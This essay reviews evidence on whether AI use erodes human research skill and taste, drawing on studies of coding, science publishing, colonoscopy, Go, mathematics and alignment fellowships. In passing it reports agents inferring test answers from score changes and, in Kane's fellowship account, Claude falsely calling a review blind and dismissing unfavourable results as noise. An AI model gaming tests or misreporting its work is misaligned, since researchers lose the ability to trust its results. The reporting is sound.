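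*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares successive cohorts of people training in an elite skill. Newer cohorts practice in a way that is consistent with using AI, but the comparison can't show that AI caused the change.

Short experiments may still shed light on parts of research taste. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested explicit knowledge, so their result probably applies best to the part of taste that Nanda calls the conceptual framework. A researcher who lets an agent handle every failed run may learn less about why a technique fails.

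Conviction somewhat resembles the persistence that Liu and colleagues measured. But their participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so skipping a problem was hardly poor judgment. The experiments provide the least evidence about the strategic picture, because participants received a fixed task and never had to choose a problem.

Research questions also differ from quiz questions because they have no known answer, and it isn't obvious whether this strengthens or weakens the effect. The assistant in the Trio study could write a perfect solution, so a participant could finish without thinking. An AI model can't do that for an open question in alignment, which leaves the researcher more reasoning to do. However, it can give a plausible answer that nobody can check for months. A novice who accepts that answer may learn nothing from the decision, or learn the wrong lesson.

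Finally, the experiments compare what people learn from the same task, but agents might let a novice finish ten projects in the time that four used to take. The novice would then learn more overall as long as each project taught more than 40% as much as before. In the Trio experiment, the group with AI help scored 50% on the quiz, which is about three-quarters of the other group's score and well above that threshold. But this calculation assumes that lessons from different projects add up. If the agent does the debugging in all ten projects, the novice may know little more about debugging after the tenth than after the first.

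### Skills that researchers may no longer need

One of Balepur and colleagues' participants asked what was "the point of learning all this" when AI could build the program. This is a fair question, since most programmers stopped learning machine code once software could reliably produce it, and few people consider this a loss. AI models have also improved greatly since GPT-4o. If an agent can use Trio correctly every time, a researcher can save an afternoon by not learning it.

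Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They expect remembering syntax and other details of writing code to matter less, and left code writing out of their quiz. They consider debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding more important, because people need these to tell whether an AI's code is wrong and why. The AI group also fell furthest behind in debugging.

One could reply that AI will soon check code better than people do, and for ordinary software that may be enough. Alignment researchers have a special reason not to rely on it completely, because whether they can trust the AI is often the question they are studying. To check an AI's experiment, a researcher still has to be able to:

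- say in advance what result to expect, and notice when a score is too good;
- trace a surprising result back to the data or code that produced it;
- recognize when a test measures something other than what it is supposed to measure, such as a model's ability to detect that it is in a test;
- think of another explanation for the result and an experiment that would rule it out.

Researchers used these skills when they caught Anthropic's agents inferring test answers from changes in their score. The skills don't require remembering a particular library's commands, but people may develop them partly by doing work that AI now does. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who already knew more about web programming understood the agent's code better than other students using the agent, even though their first programs were no better. Older skills can therefore remain useful for checking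 work even after they stop affecting the quality of the product.

Novices may not have to do everything by hand to learn a skill. In the Trio study, people who typed out the assistant's code scored no better than people who pasted it. The two participants with the highest average score let the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code.

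## Records from fields that already use AI heavily

Few experiments on AI and learning last long enough to show a field changing direction or an expert losing a skill, but several fields adopted AI years ago and have kept records since. These records cover real careers and work. However, people mostly chose for themselves when to use AI, so the records are better evidence of what changed than of why it changed.

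### Topics in 41 million research papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the largest such record, analyzes 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics to focus on scientists who use AI, not those who develop it.

A language model called BERT, trained to recognize papers that use AI from their titles and abstracts, identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75% of the total. Twelve experts labeled 1,320 papers to check the model. It scored 0.875 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when a model flags papers wrongly or misses papers it should flag. "AI" here includes decades-old statistical methods as well as neural networks and language models.

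Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Most of this gap probably reflects differences between the people who use AI and those who don't. When Hao and colleagues matched scientists who first used AI in their third year with non-users who had similar early records, the AI users were publishing only 9.6% more papers and receiving 24% more citations by their tenth year. In the unmatched comparison, prolific scientists are also more likely to count as AI users, because one AI paper is enough. If 1% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with five papers would have a 5% chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with 50 papers about a 40% chance.

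To measure the spread of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers, so each paper becomes a point in a space where distance represents difference in content. They then drew 1,000 AI papers from a discipline, found the average position **c**, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

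KE = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

Here **p**ᵢ is the position of paper *i*, and KE is knowledge extent. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers without AI. The samples must be the same size because a larger one is likely to contain a more unusual paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

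This measure depends only on the farthest paper in each sample. If that paper is at distance 12 and the other 999 are within 10, the extent is 12 whether those 999 are spread out or almost all in one spot. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy of the papers' distribution. It was lower for AI papers, so they were more concentrated as well as having a smaller extent.

The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a measure of how much science as a whole narrowed. Science narrows only if AI papers replace more varied work, not if scientists write them in addition to what they would have written anyway. Papers that share a technique may also look alike because their abstracts share its vocabulary. Comparing AI papers with papers that share a different technique would show how much this matters.

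Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists toward topics with plenty of data. AI papers make up a larger share of topics whose papers mention data more often, and this correlation grew from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. AI use had almost no correlation with prior citations or funding. Counting mentions of data is a crude measure because AI papers are themselves likely to mention it. Even among topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers covered a narrower range of research, so a shift toward data-rich topics can't fully explain the narrowing.

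The records don't show whether a scientist moved to a data-rich topic because of AI or already worked there and adopted AI because it suited the data. AI changed the direction of research only in the first case. The same problem would arise in alignment research. Teams already working on questions whose answers can be scored have the most reason to adopt agents early, so agent use would correlate with such questions even if it never changed anyone's choice of question.

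The study's other main finding is that engagement among papers citing the same earlier paper was 22% lower when that earlier paper was AI work. Engagement here is the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other. Ten papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them would give an engagement of 20%. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular paper without building on each other's work.

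A more innocent explanation is that a geologist and a cardiologist who cite the same neural network paper have little reason to cite each other. In support of this, the papers that followed an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those that followed other papers. Hao and colleagues also found that the most similar pairs of papers tended not to cite each other, which suggests duplicated work. But their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation as with one, and the most similar pair in a larger group will usually be more similar by chance.

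AI teams also included fewer junior scientists, meaning those who had not yet led a project. AI papers had an average of 1.99, 31% fewer than the 2.89 on other papers, while the number of established scientists was only 11% lower. This might matter for training, because statements of who did what on a paper show that junior scientists start out mostly running experiments and analyzing data, then take on more conceptual work until they lead projects of their own. However, junior scientists who used AI led their first project sooner, after an expected 7.33 years instead of 8.70. This could mean that they learned faster, or just that projects needed fewer people.

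About 4.8 million of the papers date from 2023 or later, the period of language models, and they show the same narrowing with less statistical certainty. But it is too early to follow careers from this period, and the method for detecting AI use is becoming less suitable. A biologist who has a chatbot write the analysis code and does not mention it in the abstract counts as a non-user, so the comparison group increasingly includes people who use AI. The database also ends in March 2025, when agents were only starting to take over coding at AI companies.

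Evidence on language models specifically is clearer about the number of papers than about their novelty. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) describe an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which scientists who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Castellacci and colleagues say that novelty and breakthroughs have not risen to match, but the studies they cite for this appeared between 2011 and 2023, which is too early to tell us much about language models. They also cite a finding that leading models from four companies tend to make the same errors in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. This weakens the hope that researchers will keep their ideas varied by using rival companies' models.

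### Doctors working without AI

Because doctors sometimes work with AI and sometimes without it, medicine offers a more direct test of whether anyone's judgment got worse, which publication records can't show. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. A common measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

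A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The plausible range for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

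The main criticism is that the study compared two periods without random assignment. Seasonal effects, other trends at the centers, or a change in which patients were examined without AI could have lowered the rate, though the drop remained after statistical adjustment. The review calls the result an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find lasting skill loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

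| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was that of the less experienced doctors while they used AI. Their higher rate afterwards mostly reflects which doctors performed the examinations. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start performed 299 of the 678 examinations in the first phase but only 56 of the 476 in the last. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the rise almost disappeared.

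The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Although one counted adenomas and the other polyps, a modest loss of skill would be consistent with both. Allowing for chance, the Polish result fits a fall of between 11% and 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors fits anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on, so the Polish doctors may have kept the skill but fallen out of the habit of searching. Even if the effect does fade, that would help an AI laboratory little, because its researchers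 are unlikely to stop using AI.

The trial is less informative about novices. The less experienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and they might have improved over that time if they had not used AI. An unchanged detection rate could therefore mean that AI slowed their learning, and the trial had no group of similar doctors who never used AI for comparison. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped improving after about 300 examinations, which makes slower learning less likely but does not rule it out. Three of the seven also did so few examinations in the last phase that the trial could have missed a modest change.

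Two other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection rates held up after AI was introduced, and the doctors with the highest rates kept improving. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. But that study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the result.

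Looking for polyps resembles one part of alignment research, which is reading long records of an agent's actions for signs of deception while a monitor flags suspicious passages. A researcher who gets used to the flags may search the unflagged passages less carefully. Looking for polyps is much less like choosing a research problem.

### Go after superhuman programs

The board game Go has had superhuman AI since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. The professionals' decisions became significantly better after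 superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had made before, and these moves were more closely associated with good play than new moves had been in the past.

Professional Go players improved partly by imitating AI programs. Choi, Kang and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and found that players chose the AI's preferred move more often after such programs became available. The improvement was greatest early in the game. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the greater uncertainty then, but openings are also the easiest part of a game to memorize. Younger players improved more than older ones, which is encouraging for novices, although all the players were already professionals.

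Players can also become more alike while making new moves. If they all adopt the same new opening, their games will soon reach positions that nobody has seen before. Amateur chess players who studied with AI did converge on similar openings. So the Go record is good evidence that learning from a superhuman program doesn't make people worse or stop them from trying new things, but weaker evidence that a whole community stays diverse.

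Every game of Go has a clear winner, and a program can measure within seconds how much a move hurt the player's position. A player therefore gets about a hundred examples of a decision and its outcome from every game, but no program can show researchers how the projects they didn't choose would have turned out.

Players also still choose every move themselves. They study with AI, but the rules forbid its help during a tournament, so they regularly exercise their own judgment and everyone can see when it fails. If a program had chosen their tournament moves, the games would have been excellent but would not have measured the players' skill. In colonoscopy with AI, by contrast, the program points things out while the doctor is still looking. Research agents can go further, making a decision and carrying it out before the researcher has formed an opinion.

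### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have had much less time to adapt than Go players. In August 2026, AI still seemed to suit a particular kind of problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's greatest successes as answers to questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. One was OpenAI's counterexample, announced in May, to a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In the same month, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted only three problems from well-known lists, such as Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize problems, that people had solved with AI that year.

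This picture was out of date within two months. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

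Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, according to djbinder. Leech and colleagues give almost the same share for OpenAI's release, 78 of 372, or 21%. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, which usually takes an argument. These counts do not support some people's earlier view that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. That would have made its success easier to dismiss as brute force, because a program can search for counterexamples by generating candidates and testing each one.

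AI clearly widened the search in one respect. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems. Each one it made progress on took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, but it made no progress on more than 90% of the 4,000. Few mathematicians could spend their careers failing that often, so many of these problems had probably received little recent attention.

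People wrote down these problems because they thought them worth solving. The counts therefore measure how well AI answers established questions, not whether it can produce good new ones. Ranking problems by how often papers mention them strengthens this bias, because a question nobody has thought of has no mentions.

It is also hard to tell from a solved problem whether the solution explored anything new. One of OpenAI's papers made a large advance toward the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the following month. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like exploitation. But the mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving this intermediate result without proving the whole hypothesis, and four other papers in the release already build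 on it.

Mathematics also differs from Go in what AI leaves for people to practice on. As djbinder points out, Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the programs become, but a theorem can't be proved for the first time twice. Students can still rework solved problems, but they lose the chance to judge whether an open problem is within reach and find out that they were wrong. New open problems will replace the old ones, but those AI leaves unsolved are likely to be harder and less suitable for beginners.

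Mathematics is most informative about alignment questions whose answers can be reliably checked. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a proof that a computer had verified in full, but there is no equivalent check for a claim that a model is honest.

### More papers and thinner papers

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers before publication, already has too few people to judge new work. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). It also received almost 9,000 support requests in September 2026. Since October 1, arXiv has temporarily limited each person to two submissions a month, including any that are rejected, while it decides how to handle AI-assisted work.

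Submissions grew fastest in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, where they rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026 while other categories roughly doubled, according to a report by 闻乐 (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. arXiv complained of more thin, narrow papers, and of "salami papers," in which researchers split one piece of work into several submissions.

A field can stay broad even if its papers are narrow, since ten thin papers on ten subjects cover more ground than one thorough paper on a single subject. Splitting one project into several papers does distort counts of what a field is studying, because one project can look like four. arXiv's complaint is based on its moderators' experience. arXiv has not published the share of thin papers in earlier years, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from lower quality and how much from growth in papers of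 every kind.

Counts of discoveries can mislead in a similar way, because more discoveries do not mean proportionally more important ones. *How much has discovery accelerated?* notes that databases of known software vulnerabilities have grown considerably faster than databases of those that attackers have exploited.

### Topics in AI safety papers

No published study appears to have measured whether AI safety papers have become concentrated on fewer topics since researchers began using agents. Hao and colleagues' data leave out computer science, where most of these papers belong, and arXiv's figures do not separate safety from the rest of AI.

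The measurement would not be difficult. Someone could sort each year's safety papers into topics, draw samples of equal size, and compare their entropy, as Wen and colleagues did with their agents' ideas. The result would be harder to interpret. Suppose safety researchers publish 100 papers one year, 60 on questions with a clear score and 40 on questions without one. Two years later they publish 400, with 320 on the first kind of question and 80 on the second. Entropy has fallen from 0.97 bits to 0.72, so the field is more concentrated, but it publishes twice as many papers on questions without a clear score. Whether this counts as narrowing depends on whether the number of those questions also grows as models become more capable.

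Even a clear fall in entropy would not show that agents caused it. New AI models, funders' priorities and the hiring plans of a few large laboratories all affect what safety researchers study, and all changed while agents were spreading. Much of the work inside companies is also never published. If a laboratory's teams received agents at different times, it could learn more from its own records by checking whether each team's choice of problems changed when its agents arrived. It would still need to know why some teams got them first. If managers started with the teams whose problems were easiest to score, the comparison would have the same flaw as the one between scientists who use AI and those who don't.

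## What researchers and research managers report

Since 2025, several surveys and sets of interviews have collected accounts from people who work with AI every day. These people notice some changes before they appear in publication records, such as which questions they have stopped asking colleagues. They can also explain why they give some tasks to an agent and do others themselves.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

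In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. The answers date from August 2025, when Anthropic's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so they describe an early stage of automation. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

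They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, this comes to roughly a sixth of the total. Some of it was exploration. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once on different approaches to a problem and found this "more creative." But the 27% also includes data dashboards, documentation and tests, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of it was exploratory. The researcher also had no way of knowing whether colleagues' copies of Claude were trying the same approaches. So even if researchers are right that they explore more individually, their field could be exploring less overall.

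Staff said they kept high-level planning and decisions that needed "taste" for themselves. However, the share of Claude Code transcripts involving design or planning rose from 1.0% in February 2025 to 9.9% in August. These figures measure share of use rather than amount of work, and much of this planning may have been routine. Staff called the boundary a "moving target," so a description of what people keep for themselves can be out of date within months.

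Some people worried about losing skills. When engineers debug a hard problem by hand, they read some documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but they also learn how the system works. Several felt they were learning less in this way. One cared more about being able to supervise Claude safely than about being able to program alone. Anthropic calls this problem the "paradox of supervision," because using Claude well requires skills that people may lose by using it. Others were unconcerned. One said that testing ideas faster had accelerated their learning, and another was sure the lost skills would come back if needed.

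One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often," but added that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. The engineer's report of fewer questions is stronger evidence than the claim about faster learning, because the engineer saw the drop directly but had to infer the learning, with fewer conversations to go on. About half of the staff reported no change in how their team collaborated.

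In remarks Anthropic published in June 2026, some staff described a larger change. One employee said work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors," in which each request for help created a little awareness of what the other person was doing. Another described days when everything breaks and they realize they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic chose these remarks from internal discussions, so they show that some people feel this way but not how many.

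The 2025 survey may also make Claude look better than it was. The first item on the study's questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. People who answer their employer by name have a reason to praise its product, so their complaints are more credible than their praise. Of the employees the researchers contacted directly, 31% responded. Respondents reported their AI use a year earlier in bands 20 percentage points wide, so the 28% is approximate.

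Anthropic's staff are also far from typical of researchers. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that only 20% had adopted coding agents.

### How well people judge their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought a large gain was plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller than this estimate.

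This caution is reasonable. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took about 20% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. On average, they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points. Models have improved greatly since then. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's opinion from February 2026 that AI probably helps developers more than it did a year earlier, although METR's newer data are very weak evidence of how much.

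People's answers also depend on whether they are estimating the speed or the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI made them three times faster but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question.

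An example adapted from METR shows how the two can differ. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week working at the old pace and four hours having AI build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9, but the research is no further along. Anthropic's poll partly avoided this problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

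METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that these employees lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier overestimates. In a survey of 18 Anthropic staff, one person thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question further would have lowered such ratings, as it had for the previous model. Estimates that change this easily are a poor basis for deciding how many junior staff to hire.

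### What hiring managers expect

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field about the people they needed. Many organizations had promising junior applicants, and sometimes the money to hire them, but too few senior people to supervise them. They therefore hired people who needed little supervision and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues who had worked with the candidate.

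The interviewees said experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents because they notice when the code is badly designed and tell the agent what to fix. Junior engineers often accept the code uncritically, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

MATS distinguishes between "Iterators," who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, and "Connectors," who create new agendas. At the time, organizations mostly wanted Iterators. Within two years, most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable as AI took over more daily execution. MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential and most elusive skill to develop.

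The report summarizes one interviewer's impressions and gives few counts. MATS also trains junior researchers, so it has an interest in showing that the field needs better training. The remarks about uncritical juniors deserve more weight than the forecasts because managers see the code themselves. But junior engineers also wrote bad code before AI, and the code doesn't show managers what its author learned from the rewrite. The forecasts are harder to assess because MATS had not systematically checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

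At least one senior researcher has already stopped asking students to run short experiments on new ideas. Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to explore an idea by putting together a rough test or giving a student something short to run. Now he uses Claude Code to get a first answer, which takes a few days of computing and nobody else's time. Students who ran these experiments quickly learned which of an experienced researcher's hunches were right.

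AI could also ease the shortage of mentors. Suppose a mentor has six hours a week, and each junior needs one hour of technical help and one hour of discussion about what to do next. The mentor can take three juniors. If AI provides the technical help, the mentor can take six and still spend an hour with each discussing what to do next. The MATS interviewees said automation was raising the standard that new people had to meet, and did not report that it was easing the mentor shortage in this way.

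### The case for funding taste instead of implementation

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, turns similar expectations into a staffing plan. David Africa wrote it in March 2026 for a team that does alignment research and also advises on grants. It divides research into four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
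| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Possible to delegate by mid-2027 in experimental machine learning, if recent trends continue |
| Formalization | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain, but no large change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which dangers the field should study | Probably the last to be automated |

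Africa argues that formalization, not execution, limits most alignment research. Three of the five research agendas the team considered explicitly lacked precise questions. An AI model can suggest 20 ways to define a problem, but a person still has to recognize which one captures the original concern. As execution takes less work, each good decision about direction leads to more research. Africa recommends that the field stop funding people for implementation and invest heavily in researchers with good taste.

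The forecast for specified execution has held up fairly well, judging by Anthropic's reports of how Claude runs experiments. Africa expected mathematical theory to lag behind experimental work by 6–12 months, and OpenAI released its solutions to hundreds of open mathematics problems seven months later. The evidence that formalization and judgment will remain human is weaker. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin," and the evidence on judgment is mostly a lack of claims that AI can do it. Africa has low confidence in the recommendation to hire many people with good taste.

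Even if all the forecasts are right, they are only about the value of the results of implementation work. If people learn taste by doing this work, it also has value as training, and a funder who only compares a junior researcher's salary with the price of an agent will miss that.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers with good taste, a tenth of them leave each year, and it takes four years to train a replacement. If half of all juniors succeed, the field must take on 20 a year and support about 80 at any time. If funders stop funding new juniors, those already in training will replace the researchers who leave for the next four years, so the total will stay at 100. It will then fall by a tenth each year, to about 53 by the end of the tenth year. These numbers are invented, but there would be a delay with any similar numbers, and during it the policy would seem harmless.

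The shortage wouldn't matter if AI acquired good taste within those four years. Experienced people from other fields could also fill some of the gap, as long as those fields were still training juniors. If working with agents halved the time it takes to develop taste, the field would need 40 junior positions instead of 80.

Much therefore depends on which part of implementation develops taste. Typing the code may contribute little, while working out whether a run failed because of the idea or the code probably contributes more. A funder could accept Africa's view of what implementation is worth and still pay juniors to do some of it, provided they diagnose failed runs themselves.

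### Nanda on learning with language models

Neel Nanda thinks language models are very good for beginners. In an interview recorded in July 2025 for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that they greatly help junior people get closer to the frontier of a field, and that anyone entering a field without them is making a mistake. Nanda had mentored about 50 people by then and led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The advice is mostly about how to avoid being passive:

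- Instead of asking for a summary of a paper, ask for exercises that test your understanding and for feedback on your answers.
- Explain the paper in your own words and ask the model what you missed.
- To avoid flattery, present your work as someone else's and ask for brutal criticism.
- Give one model's answer to a model from another company and ask it to find the flaws.
- Describe your plan for entering a field and ask what it leaves out.

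If the main benefit of a coding task is the experience, Nanda recommends writing the code yourself and using the model only as a tutor. If you just need a result and will never build on the code, Nanda says an agent can do everything. Nanda's enthusiasm is therefore consistent with the worry that novices who delegate everything learn little, and with the results of the experiment with 52 programmers.

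The checks are less reliable for questions of taste. Models from different companies can share mistakes, and a model told to find flaws may invent some. Nanda prefers too many criticisms to too few, but a novice then needs judgment to decide which ones are real. The interview also predates the agents that now run whole experiments. At the time, Nanda considered language models good at junior-level work and quite bad at expert work.

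Nanda calls mentorship one of the most useful ways to get into research, according to the interviewer Wiblin's summary of part of their conversation, and does not present language models as a replacement for mentors. Nanda also says that a PhD can be a better place than industry to learn to set new agendas, because students are often free to pursue whatever they like. Call, Sanchez-Lanier and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Towards a research renaissance* that AI can help early-career researchers start real inquiry sooner when they also have careful mentoring.

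### One fellow's experience

*MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (Kane, 2026) is a later account by someone learning alignment research with agents. Boyd Kane had no formal research experience before the fellowship, which ran from January to March 2026, and used Claude Code for all coding. Kane clearly benefited from faster feedback. At first Kane left experiments to run overnight, then learned to use 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of two for eight hours. This takes the same amount of computing, but the result arrives in time to try something else that day.

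Kane's attention soon limited how many experiments could run at once. Kane could manage two, with Claude also doing some small analyses. When Kane tried four, all of them had critical logical flaws, because Kane could not keep enough details in mind to supervise Claude properly. A novice with ten agents may therefore not get ten times as many useful lessons.

Detecting Claude's mistakes also required scientific judgment. Kane sometimes asked it to set up a blind review, in which another copy of Claude guessed what behavior a dataset contained. Claude would often put the name of the behavior in the file name, then report that the review had been blind. It also dismissed unfavorable results as noise. Finding such errors is good practice in deciding which results to trust. Researchers would get less of this practice with more reliable agents, and the remaining errors would probably be harder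 to find.

Kane's two mentors reviewed the week's experiments every Thursday. Kane sometimes learned at these reviews that a full day had gone into something "doomed from the start," and found this painful but very educational. The mentors also gave their team about five of the 12 weeks to explore ideas before choosing a project, while Kane had the impression that most teams took no more than two. Speed alone evidently didn't lead teams to explore for longer. Talking with other fellows also helped, because Kane found out that other people were already working on two ideas Kane would have pursued, which an AI model could not have known from published work.

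This is one person's account of an unusual team, and Kane can't know how the same three months would have gone without Claude. The specific failures Kane describes are more convincing than a general claim to have learned a lot. Kane also admits to repeating some mistakes in setting up experiments, believing each time that it would not happen again. Those mistakes show within days. If people still misjudge whether they have learned to avoid them, they are likely to be worse at judging whether their choice of problems has improved.

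### Where doctoral students draw the line

*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analyzes a survey that asked 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine how comfortable they were using AI for five research tasks. *Nature* ran the survey in May and June 2025 with volunteers from 107 countries. About 52% were comfortable using AI to summarize the literature, but only about 30% were comfortable using it to design experiments, to collect and analyze data, or to write a paper.

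Angelini and Lyrvall used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four groups:

- "Division of labour" (44%): fairly comfortable with AI for literature tasks, much less so for the others.
- "Status quo" (34%): uncomfortable with AI for every task.
- "All-purpose" (16%): comfortable with AI for every task.
- "Undecided" (7%): mostly answered "don't know."

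Many of these students seem to want to do the work that develops research judgment. But the students were not asked why, and Angelini and Lyrvall warn that comfort with delegating may reflect familiarity with the tools or doubts about their reliability. The survey also doesn't show what students actually do, since a student who dislikes delegating data analysis may still delegate it if everyone else in the group publishes faster that way.

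The students also differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in which tasks they would leave to AI. The two companies let AI run experiments but have people choose them. Of the students, 50% were uncomfortable with AI collecting and analyzing data, slightly more than the 45% who were uncomfortable with it designing experiments. Students in their first two years did not differ detectably from those further along. Most of the students answered before coding agents had reached their fields, so later students may start out with different habits.

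## Whether AI models are acquiring research taste themselves

Losing human research taste would matter much less if AI models soon had reliably better taste, because people value taste for the good research it leads to. Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability," which models fail at for a time and then get good at, as they did with explaining jokes. Africa expected strategic judgment to be the last kind of research work that AI takes over.

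This replacement argument works only if models become good at the decisions people would stop learning to make before today's experienced researchers leave. Someone must also be able to tell that the models have become good at them. Several tests from 2026 bear on this, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Judging safety proposals

The test closest to alignment research is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program. *TASTE* measured how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions, such as why defenses that score well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set independently, then discussed their disagreements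 in pairs and revised their scores.

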